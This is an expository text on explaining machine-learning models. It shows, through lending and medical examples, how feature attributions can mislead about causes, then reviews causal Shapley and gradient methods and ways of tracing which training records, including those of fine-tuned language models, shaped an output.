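A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some random variation, and the arrows never form a loop. Three small patterns explain many of the cases in which association and causation differ:

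- **Chain:** losing a job leads to late payments, which lead to default. Job loss and default are associated because one causes the other, but the association disappears among people with the same payment record.
- **Confounder:** hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings. The two are associated although neither affects the other, and the association disappears among days with the same temperature.
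- **Collider:** diabetes and a large breakfast both raise blood glucose. The two are unrelated in the population, but they become associated among people with the same glucose level.

Holding a variable fixed removes a misleading association if the variable is a confounder, but creates one if it is a collider. The data alone often don't show which it is.

The do-operator distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(default | late payments) is the default rate among people who happen to pay late, while P(default | do(late payments)) is the rate if something made everyone pay late, whatever their circumstances. In the graph, "do" deletes all arrows into the variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it. Janzing and colleagues applied the same notation to the entries a program receives, whereas here it applies to the facts about a person.

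How much a model relies on a feature doesn't reliably show whether that feature causes the outcome. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) showed this by simulating small systems. A cause that affected the outcome only through another input feature got a low SHAP score, because the model could use the other feature instead. An effect of the outcome, like a symptom of a disease, got a high score, although changing it would not have changed the outcome.

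### Two stories that fit the lending table

Suppose late payments lead to fees, the fees increase debt, and late payments and debt together cause default. A causal diagram of this example has arrows from late payments to debt and from both to default.

In the job-loss story, neither late payment nor high debt affects default. Of every 100 applicants, 20 have lost a job. All 20 pay late, five in six have high debt, and 70% default. Of the other 80, a quarter pay late, one in six has high debt, and 10% default. Within each group, late payment, high debt and default are unrelated.

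These shares reproduce the lending table exactly. For example, the people with both problems consist of 20 × 5/6 = 16.7 who lost a job and 80 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 3.3 who did not, for a total of 20. The expected number of defaults among them is 0.7 × 16.7 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 12.

| Quantity | Late-payment story | Job-loss story |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output for our applicant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Output after deleting the late payments from the file | 0.10 | 0.10 |
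| Real risk for people like our applicant if something had prevented their late payments | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Default rate among all applicants if nobody paid late | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Both stories lead to the same table, so training produces the same model. Any attribution calculated from the table and the model is therefore the same under both stories, whatever its baseline or value function. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the stories, because they would only make the estimates of the same shares more precise.

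Recording whether borrowers lost their jobs would help separate the effect of job loss from that of late payment. In the job-loss scenario, people who kept their jobs default at a rate of 10% whether or not they paid late. Among people who lost their jobs, late payers can't be compared with on-time payers, because everyone in that group paid late.

### When a model's response indicates a cause

Cheng and colleagues worked out conditions under which experiments on a model reveal causes. They switch one yes/no feature from "no" to "yes" in every record, keep the other features fixed, and average the change in output. For the lending model, the average change is 0.22 for late payments and 0.16 for debt.

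They prove that, under four conditions, the average is non-zero for direct causes and zero for everything else. The model must reproduce the true probabilities, the associations in the data must match those implied by the graph, no input feature may be an effect of the outcome, and every cause must be measured. The late-payment story meets all four conditions. The job-loss story has an unmeasured cause, yet the averages are still 0.22 and 0.16.

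When experts judge whether a model makes sense, Cheng and colleagues accept a feature as a substitute for a cause that was not measured. Late payments, for example, would be an acceptable substitute for job loss. But advice based on such a feature can still be useless, because paying on time would not reverse the job loss.

### A feature that only removes noise

In the lending example, the misleading features are at least associated with default. A feature can also get a large score when it has no association with the outcome at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example

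$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where *s* is the signal to be predicted and *d* is an unrelated disturbance. One sensor might record a patient's seizure activity together with electrical noise, while a second sensor, far from the seizure, records only the noise. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *s* exactly.

Suppose *s* is 3 and *d* is 2, so the sensors read 5 and 2 and the model returns 3. With a baseline of zero for both, *x*₁ scores +5 and *x*₂ scores −2. The second sensor gets a large score although its readings are unrelated to seizures. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age played the same role in the earlier blood-pressure example.

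A conditional value function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If *s* and *d* both follow a bell curve around zero with equal spread, the best estimate of *s* from a reading of 5 on the first sensor is 2.5, and the second sensor alone gives no information about *s*. The second sensor's score is then (0 + 0.5)/2 = +0.25, so the score has changed sign.

Changing an entry and changing the world also have different effects on the output here. Raising the entry for *x*₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. Raising the noise itself by 1 increases both readings and leaves the output unchanged. Neither change affects the patient's seizures.

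In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for what common methods return in a similar two-feature problem. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with either value function all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The smallest input change that altered the model's decision also changed the suppressor. In some versions of the problem, the suppressor's weight was more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not have excluded it.

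A few methods did return zero for the suppressor. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the training data. The output in the sensor example is *s*, which is unrelated to *x*₂, so *x*₂ gets zero. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the data's correlations as well as the model. Their proof covers only a linear problem with one perfect suppressor, and real suppressors usually carry a little information about the target.

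Examining each feature separately also avoids suppressors, but it misses features that matter only together. If the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin alone is unrelated to the outcome, but the two together determine it.

### Breakfast and diabetes

A misleading score can also point in an absurd direction. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

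$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate intake, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and *U* is random noise. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are. The probability of diabetes given both measurements is approximately

$$P(Y=1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)}}.$$

For a patient with a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is above 0.99 if they ate 20 units of carbohydrate, 0.66 if they ate 60, and below 0.01 if they ate 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes.

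For the patient who ate 100 units, carbohydrate intake leaves the overall probability of 0.15 unchanged if it comes first. If glucose comes first, it raises the probability to 0.37, and carbohydrate intake then lowers it to almost zero. Carbohydrate intake therefore gets a Shapley value of about −0.18 and glucose gets +0.04. Martin and Haufe also found that high intakes tended to get negative values in 10,000 simulated patients. Someone could easily conclude from these values that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

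Glucose is a collider here, and the second order compares patients who share a glucose reading. That comparison creates an association between breakfast and diabetes that doesn't exist in the population.

The same thing can happen to a real risk factor. In another of their simulations, a high body-mass index (BMI) makes diabetes more likely, and both BMI and diabetes raise two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values tended to be negative for high BMI, the opposite of its actual effect.

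### Are such scores wrong?

Haufe and colleagues argue that these scores fail to serve the purposes people use them for. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is associated with the outcome. Without this requirement, a doctor who sees a high score for an irrelevant feature might reject a good model. A high score for gender might look like discrimination even if the model only uses gender to correct another measurement. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to models that people can read. In the sensor example, the weights in *x*₁ − *x*₂ can mislead people even though they are visible.

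Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal scores supports the opposite view. The model uses the second sensor. If that sensor failed and returned zero, the output for our patient would rise from 3 to 5, and an engineer looking for the fault would need to know that the model depends on the sensor. A method that met Haufe and colleagues' requirement would hide this dependence by giving the sensor a score of zero.

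Gjølbye and colleagues try to satisfy both sides with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a simple formula to the model near the case, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with the formula's output among similar training records. They use this output instead of the true labels because using the labels would explain the task rather than the model. In a test with a suppressor and two interacting features, PatternLocal assigned the suppressor almost no importance, unlike LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients. But the engineer would therefore get no warning about the second sensor.

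The −2 correctly describes how the output depends on an entry, but it is an error to take it as evidence that the second sensor detects seizures. Haufe and colleagues are right that people often make this inference, since "important" can mean either. An analyst can prevent the confusion by writing "the output depends on this entry" or "this feature is associated with the disease", whichever the method supports.

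### Shapley values with a causal graph

Some methods add causal knowledge to the calculation. Do-Shapley values use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where *Y* is the real outcome. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, treat them as the same thing as causal Shapley values, a name from earlier work.

Do-Shapley values have a drawback in diagnosis. Neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes, so both get zero, although glucose is the very evidence the doctor needs. Martin and Haufe therefore propose cc-Shapley values, where "cc" stands for causal context. The feature being scored is observed as usual, but the other features are set from outside:

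$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr].$$

The score is the Shapley-weighted average of this difference over all sets *S*. In the breakfast example, setting glucose from outside breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so the misleading association doesn't arise. Carbohydrates get a score of zero and glucose keeps its +0.04.

These are the scores for our applicant under three possible graphs, with late payments first and debt second:

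| Assumed graph | Do-Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments increase debt, and both cause default | 0.24, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21 |
| Debt leads to late payments, and both cause default | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.25 |
| Job loss causes all three | 0, 0 | 0.18, 0.21 |

All three rows fit the same 100 records, so the differences come entirely from the assumed arrows.

The last row also shows that cc-Shapley values don't identify what to change. Late payments score +0.18 as evidence of default, although preventing them wouldn't make default less likely. The scores also don't have to add up to the change in the prediction. In the breakfast example they total 0.04, while the probability fell by 0.15. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the scored feature differently from the others.

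The do-Shapley values also depend on whether *Y* is the real outcome or the model's output. If it is the model's output, the values in the last row become +0.20 and +0.18, the same as the marginal scores. Preventing late payments would change the applicant's file, and therefore the score, even if it didn't change the risk.

Both methods require a known graph and a lot of computation. Witter and colleagues reduce the computation for do-Shapley values by using the fact that many interventions are equivalent. If job loss affects default only through late payments, then setting job loss makes no difference once late payments are set. They also show that, when some causes are unmeasured, checking the effect of each feature separately is enough to tell in advance whether the data and graph determine the scores. Their experiments measure how closely faster estimates match the exact scores for a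 given graph, so they don't test whether the graph is right.

Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley's main idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature acted mostly as a collider, observing it changed the first feature's apparent importance considerably, but setting it changed almost nothing. In protein data with a published causal graph, the protein PKC on its own had a slight positive relation with the target. cc-Shapley preserved this relation, whereas ordinary Shapley values made it mixed or negative. Their theory assumes that all common causes are measured, and the approach doesn't suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

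### Following the arrows with gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant for data with thousands of features. Ordinary Integrated Gradients credits only the features the model uses directly. The causal version passes some of that credit back to the features that caused them.

Suppose a model uses only debt as an input and raises the predicted risk by 0.01 for every extra 100 owed. An applicant owes 1,000 more than the baseline and has missed four payments, each of which added 200 in fees. The ordinary method attributes the whole 0.10 increase to debt, while the causal method attributes 0.08 to the missed payments and 0.02 to debt.

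To do this, a program trains a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. It then splits each feature's change from baseline to case into the part its causes predict and the remainder. Michiels and colleagues describe the result as "true to the data rather than to the model", and advise against using it to debug a model. In the example, the missed payments get most of the credit, although they are not an input to the model.

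In simulations with known effects, the method almost perfectly ranked the features that had no causes of their own. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well but took hours instead of minutes. For this test, both methods received the true equations linking the features, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. In real data on immune cells, the method ranked known regulators of the response higher than two standard methods did, but the graph and the list of correct answers were both approximate.

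### Learning effects without a graph

FADO removes the need to supply a graph. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated tables for which they knew the true effects. Given a new table, it estimates for each feature

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y},$$

where +1 and −1 mean one standard deviation above and below the feature's average, and σ<sub>Y</sub> is the standard deviation of the outcome.

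This is possible because the direction of an effect can sometimes be inferred from the data. If *y* equals *x* plus independent noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, the errors from predicting *y* with a straight line are independent of *x*, but the errors from predicting *x* the same way are not independent of *y*. The lending table's yes/no columns fit all the stories above equally well, so the direction can't be inferred from them. FADO can then at best average the effects across the stories, weighted by how common each kind was in its training simulations.

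On simulated systems, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects for several types of relationship. The correlation fell to 0.79 for linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the direction of causation can't be inferred from the data, and to 0.83 with hidden common causes. SHAP's correlations were between 0.48 and 0.64 in these settings. The test systems came from the same families as the training systems, which favours FADO.

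Results on real data were less convincing. In one marketing experiment, a company had randomly chosen which customers received an e-mail. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome, so changing it could not affect the outcome. But FADO estimated the column's effect at +1.03 and the e-mail's effect at −0.01, below what the experiment had found.

Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. But the trials assigned treatment at random, so the plain difference between the groups in each table was already the causal effect. The test therefore doesn't show that FADO can handle confounding.

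### Wrong arrows and unmeasured causes

Michiels and colleagues tested how much an incorrect graph matters, using simulated cells in which a small set of genes drives development. They altered the arrows among those genes and measured how well Causal Integrated Gradients still found the genes, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8.

| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
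|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more damage than removing half of them. False arrows did little harm, probably because they linked genes with no real connection, so the second model learned to ignore them. This is less reassuring for the lender, because a false arrow from late payments to debt in the job-loss story would join two variables that really are associated, and the second model would learn a strong link.

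An unmeasured common cause is harder to handle because no choice of second model can fix it. Causal Integrated Gradients attributes the hidden cause's influence to the feature it affects, as if it were that feature's direct effect. FADO made similar errors in tests with noisy copies of a hidden cause. The copies had no effect on the outcome, but FADO's estimates of their effects averaged 0.34 to 0.81 in size, depending on the type of outcome. An ordinary regression's estimates were closer to zero, averaging 0.06 to 0.37.

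### Attributions published as findings

Researchers often draw conclusions about the world from ordinary attributions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They typically claimed that a feature had a positive impact on the outcome or mattered more than another. One paper used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

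Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which the outcome was a simple weighted sum of the features. SHAP and LIME scores typically did not match the true weights and often had the wrong sign, and the match got worse with more features. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

Part of the mismatch for SHAP follows from its definition. In a linear model, a feature with a below-average value gets a score with the opposite sign to its coefficient, as with the low income in the previous section. Dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average improved the match, as did averaging scores over several accurate models, but neither removed the problem.

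Passing their test also wouldn't establish a causal claim, because the true weights describe how the outcome varies with each feature, which may differ from the effect of changing that feature. In the job-loss story, even a perfect description of the table would lead to the wrong advice. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use these scores to suggest hypotheses and test those hypotheses by other means.

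### What would support a causal claim

The most direct test is a randomised trial. The lender could offer automatic payments to a random half of new borrowers and compare default rates between the two halves. Because the offer is random, job loss can't influence who gets it. If the offer prevented every late payment, 10% of the borrowers who got it would default in the late-payment story, compared with 22% of the others. In the job-loss story, 22% of both groups would default. A real offer would prevent only some late payments, so the lender would need enough borrowers to detect a smaller difference. Comparing only the people who accepted the offer would bring the confounding back, because people with steady jobs may be more likely to accept.

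If a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people and not others, much as a trial would. Suppose a computer failure at one bank makes thousands of its customers miss a payment. The lender could compare their later defaults with those of customers at a similar bank. The comparison supports a causal claim only if the two groups were alike beforehand and the failure affected default only through the missed payments. The analyst must argue for both conditions. Showing that default rates at the two banks had moved together for years would support the first.

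The remaining option is to rely on existing records and defend a causal graph. The analyst justifies each arrow and each missing arrow, measures the suspected common causes, and checks the graph's predictions against the records. Under the job-loss explanation, late payers who kept their jobs should default at 10%. If the records showed 40%, the explanation would be wrong.

The analyst can estimate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain an association. In the lending example, a hidden cause that affects one applicant in five and raises the default rate from 10% to 70% can explain the whole association between late payment and default. If other evidence showed that losing a job raises the default rate only to 20%, job loss could not be the full explanation, because 40% of late payers default.

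## Finding the training records behind an output

Our applicant's output of 0.60 depends on past borrowers' records as well as the applicant's own. Leave-one-out measures each past borrower's effect on that output by deleting the borrower's record and retraining the model. In a single tree whose tests stay fixed, simple arithmetic gives the same result. For large ensembles and neural networks, most methods estimate the effect from the already trained model.

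### The records in a leaf

A leaf returns the average outcome of the training records that reached it, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Our applicant's leaf holds 20 records with 12 defaults. Each of these records has a weight of 1/20, and the other 80 people have no weight. If the tree keeps its tests, deleting record *i* from a leaf with *n* records and an average outcome of *ȳ* changes the output by

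$$\frac{\bar y - y_i}{n-1}.$$

This reproduces the earlier results of 0.58 without one of the defaulters and 0.63 without one of the people who repaid. Removing one repayment changes the score more than removing one default because repayments are less common in this leaf. All twelve defaulters have the same influence, so nothing in the tree singles out one of them as the person behind the score.

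### Weights in a forest

A random forest averages its trees, so its output is also a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1[\,i \text{ shares } x\text{'s leaf in tree } t\,]}{n_t(x)}.$$

Here *T* is the number of trees and *n<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the number of records in the case's leaf in tree *t*. If a tree's random resample includes a record twice, the record counts twice in that tree.

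Suppose the lender has a forest of three trees, which test only late payments, only debt, and both. To keep the arithmetic simple, each tree uses all 100 records. The trees return 0.40, 0.43 and 0.60 for our applicant, which average 0.48. The weights are:

| Past borrowers | People | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and high debt | 20 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| Late payments only | 20 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
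| High debt only | 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the weights of the 17 defaulters in the first three rows gives 0.48 again. A lender could therefore list the borrowers who counted most towards a score. The list is exact for the finished forest, but it leaves out how the same outcomes influenced the program's choice of tests.

In boosting, a training record can also affect leaves it never reached, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. In the earlier two-tree example, a test for late payments gave 0.40 and a test for debt added 0.13. Suppose the lender deletes a defaulter who had late payments but low debt, and both trees keep their tests. The first tree's value falls to 15/39, or 0.385. This leaves larger errors among people with high debt, so the second tree's correction for them rises from 0.133 to 0.144, even though the deleted person was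 never in that leaf. The total falls by only 0.005.

This small model's output is still a weighted sum of outcomes, but each of the 50 people with neither problem gets a weight of about −0.006, even though none of them shares a leaf with our applicant. When the trees add up log-odds, as they usually do for yes/no outcomes, the leaf values are no longer proportional to the outcomes, so fixed weights can't describe the output.

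### Deleting one record and retraining

Leave-one-out rebuilds the whole model, so it includes every effect of the deletion, even a change in which tests the tree uses. But its results can be hard to use, as the near-tie between the lender's two possible first tests shows.

Suppose the lender allows only one test. The tree tests late payments, and our applicant gets 16/40, or 0.40. These are the results of retraining after several deletions:

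| Deleted records | Test after retraining | Our applicant's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late payments | 0.400 |
| One defaulter with late payments and low debt | High debt | 0.433 |
| All four such defaulters | High debt | 0.433 |
| One late payer who repaid | Late payments | 0.410 |
| Four late payers who repaid | Late payments | 0.444 |

Deleting one of the four defaulters raises the risk because it makes the program test debt instead. If the test had stayed the same, the deletion would have lowered the risk to 0.385. Leave-one-out ranks these four people as having done the most to keep the risk down. But deleting all four has no more effect than deleting one, and deleting four lower-ranked people has a larger effect. So even an exact ranking of single deletions can fail to identify the group whose deletion would have the largest effect.

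Data Shapley deals with this by averaging a record's effect over all subsets of the other records, which takes far more retraining. A faster version trains a few thousand models on random subsets and compares those that include the record with those that don't.

### Faster estimates for boosted trees

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) presents two methods that avoid rebuilding the trees by assuming that deleting one record leaves all the tests unchanged. LeafRefit removes the record and recalculates the leaf values in every tree. LeafInfluence instead calculates how fast the leaf values change when the record gets slightly more weight. Both methods still have to follow the change from tree to tree, because a new value in one leaf alters the errors that all later trees correct.

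BoostIn, which Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, introduced, skips most of that work:

1. For each tree, check whether the training record and the case share a leaf. If not, the tree contributes nothing.
2. If they do, estimate how extra weight on the record would change that leaf's value.
3. Multiply this by how fast the loss for the case changes with the output at that stage of training. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
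4. Add up the results over all trees.

In the two-tree example, BoostIn would count the fall of about 0.015 in the first tree's leaf and miss the partly offsetting rise of 0.010 in the second. Its estimate for that record would be about three times too large. Using loss also creates a practical problem, because loss compares the output with a known outcome and nobody knows yet whether our applicant will repay. The analyst has to assume an outcome or track the output itself.

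Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 datasets with four popular boosting programs. In the main test, they took 100 cases per dataset. For each case, they ranked the training records by influence, deleted the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model and measured how much the loss for that case rose. BoostIn did as well as or better than the other methods in most of their five tests. It was also more than 10,000 times as fast as LeafInfluence, which took longer than plain retraining. LeafRefit and simple measures of similarity did better than BoostIn in a test that changed the labels of influential records instead of deleting them.

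Leave-one-out was only slightly better than deleting records at random. It found the most influential record, but on average, deleting its top two records had less effect than deleting only the top one. Recalculating the ranking after every deletion helped, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still overtook leave-one-out as more records were deleted. Since LeafRefit differs from leave-one-out only in keeping the tests fixed, Brophy and colleagues attribute leave-one-out's weaker results to changes in the trees' structure, as in the one-test example above. An analyst who wants to know the effect of one disputed record should retrain without it, but BoostIn is better for finding a group of records worth inspecting.

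### Influence functions for networks

A neural network has no leaves, but its parameters change smoothly when a record gets more or less weight. Influence functions use this to estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss *L* over *n* records. Giving record *z* a little extra weight ε changes the minimum to

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

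At a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Gradients here measure change with respect to the model's parameters, not its inputs. Differentiating the condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

*H* is the Hessian, a grid of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For an output *f*, the chain rule then gives

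$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Deleting the record means setting ε to −1/*n*, so the estimated change in the output is this expression times −1/*n*. The last factor shows the direction in which the record pushes the parameters, the inverse Hessian shows how far they move, and the first factor shows how the output changes as they move.

We can check the estimate on the applicant's group of 20 records. If the group's risk θ is the only parameter and each record has a loss of ½(θ − *y*)², the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for a defaulter is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Deleting a defaulter changes θ by an estimated −0.4/20 = −0.020, compared with an exact change of −0.021. For someone who repaid, the estimate is +0.030 and the exact change is +0.032.

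The formula works well here because the loss has a single minimum and the model's parameters are exactly at it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues explain in *Under the Influence* (2026) why neural networks usually violate these conditions. Developers rarely train a network until the loss stops falling, so the gradient isn't zero. The loss can also be flat in some directions, which leaves the Hessian without an inverse, or curve downwards, which means the parameters aren't at a minimum. The usual fixes make the inverse well behaved, but the formula then no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

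Leave-one-out retraining is itself a noisy benchmark for neural networks. Two training runs on the same records can produce different models because of random starting values and a different order of the data, and this variation can easily hide the effect of removing one record.

Different methods may also estimate different effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score is undefined until someone specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training record, and how the model responds to that change. They tested this on images of clothing with a simple model whose loss has one minimum, so they could compute the effects accurately. When they ranked records by the effect of a single training step on each one, the ranking was almost unrelated to the one they got by letting the model settle at a new minimum. Explaining the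 model's raw score for a class instead of its loss also changed the ranking considerably. These choices are similar to choosing a baseline for input features, and analysts should make them before comparing methods.

### Making the calculation affordable

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with the Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each. One describes the layer's typical inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. Both methods ignore curvature that links different layers.

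TRAK instead shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a grid of random numbers, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from these short lists. TrackStar works similarly but also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, which stops a few records with huge gradients from topping every ranking.

Other methods follow the training run, so they don't need to assume that the network reached a minimum. The simplest, TracIn, compares the gradients for the record and the case at several saved stages of training and adds up the results. A fuller version estimates the effect of leaving a record out of update *s*, one of *T* updates, as

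$$\eta_s\,\nabla \ell(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

Here ℓ is the loss for the case, η<sub>t</sub> is the step size (the learning rate) at update *t*, and *H<sub>t</sub>* is the curvature at that update. The product in brackets accounts for the later updates, each of which may enlarge or shrink the record's effect.

This formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which also takes earlier gradients into account. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula for AdamW. They then replayed training with single records left out and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects:

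| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the estimates were still poor for the larger model at the higher learning rate. Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of updates after the record appears. This is discouraging for long training runs, where a record may appear hundreds of thousands of updates before the end.

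MAGIC, another method of this kind, differentiates through the whole training run to find how the final output depends on each record's weight. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC reached a rank correlation of 0.833 with actual deletions on GPT-2, against 0.845 for the AdamW formula, which was also faster. Both correlations are high, but the test was easy in two ways. The run had only 512 short text sequences in batches of 32, or 16 updates, and the replay kept the data in the same order, which removed most of the random variation. MAGIC also requires a lot of computation when there are many outputs to explain.

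The software now runs on much larger models than those used to test its accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran gradient comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors, and measured speed and memory. Their largest comparison with actual deletions used a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Tracing invented facts

If deleting records and retraining takes too much computation, researchers can instead teach a model something that only certain documents contain and check whether a method finds those documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They further trained, or fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents about invented facts. In one task, the documents taught that a made-up function always returns a certain made-up value. In the other, they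 taught arbitrary rules, such as which queue to send a stalled vehicle to.

The questions used wording that appeared in none of the documents about the fact. For a fact with *N* supporting documents, Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top *N*. A perfect ranking scores 1, and with 50 facts a random ranking would score about 0.02, however many documents supported each fact.

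For the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for the other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35. When Yu and colleagues added documents that copied the form of the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. On the rule task, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

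BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout. Matching words was easy here because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary. Even so, the result shows that the gradient-based methods missed evidence that a simple word search could find.

Yu and colleagues found that much of the fall in recall came from how the methods turned gradients into scores. Part of it could also come from repetition in the training data. If 50 documents teach the same thing, deleting one hardly matters, much as fixing one of two grounds for refusal doesn't reverse the decision. A method that estimates the effect of deleting one document should then give each a tiny score, and small errors could scramble the ranking.

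Language models train on cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient equals

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Once the model has learned a fact, it gives the token that states the fact a high probability. At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth, so the most relevant word in the document contributes almost nothing. Averaging over all the other words then dilutes the signal further. Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds loss to compute the gradients and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For the simplest method, which just multiplies gradients together, recall changed as follows on a function dataset with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added:

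| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the datasets. For one question about a rule, a supporting document moved from 1,499th of 1,500 to 12th.

Better retrieval doesn't guarantee a better estimate of what the model would have done without a document, especially since the new scores use a different loss from the one in training. Yu and colleagues tested this on an existing set of real-world facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest number of deletions, using log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so changing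 the loss is the safer recommendation. All the questions had one-token answers, and nobody knows how many tokens to keep with ordinary data.

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported applying the controlled approach to pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model without them to confirm that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. Influence methods found relevant sentences on average, but some of the top-ranked sentences lacked the property.

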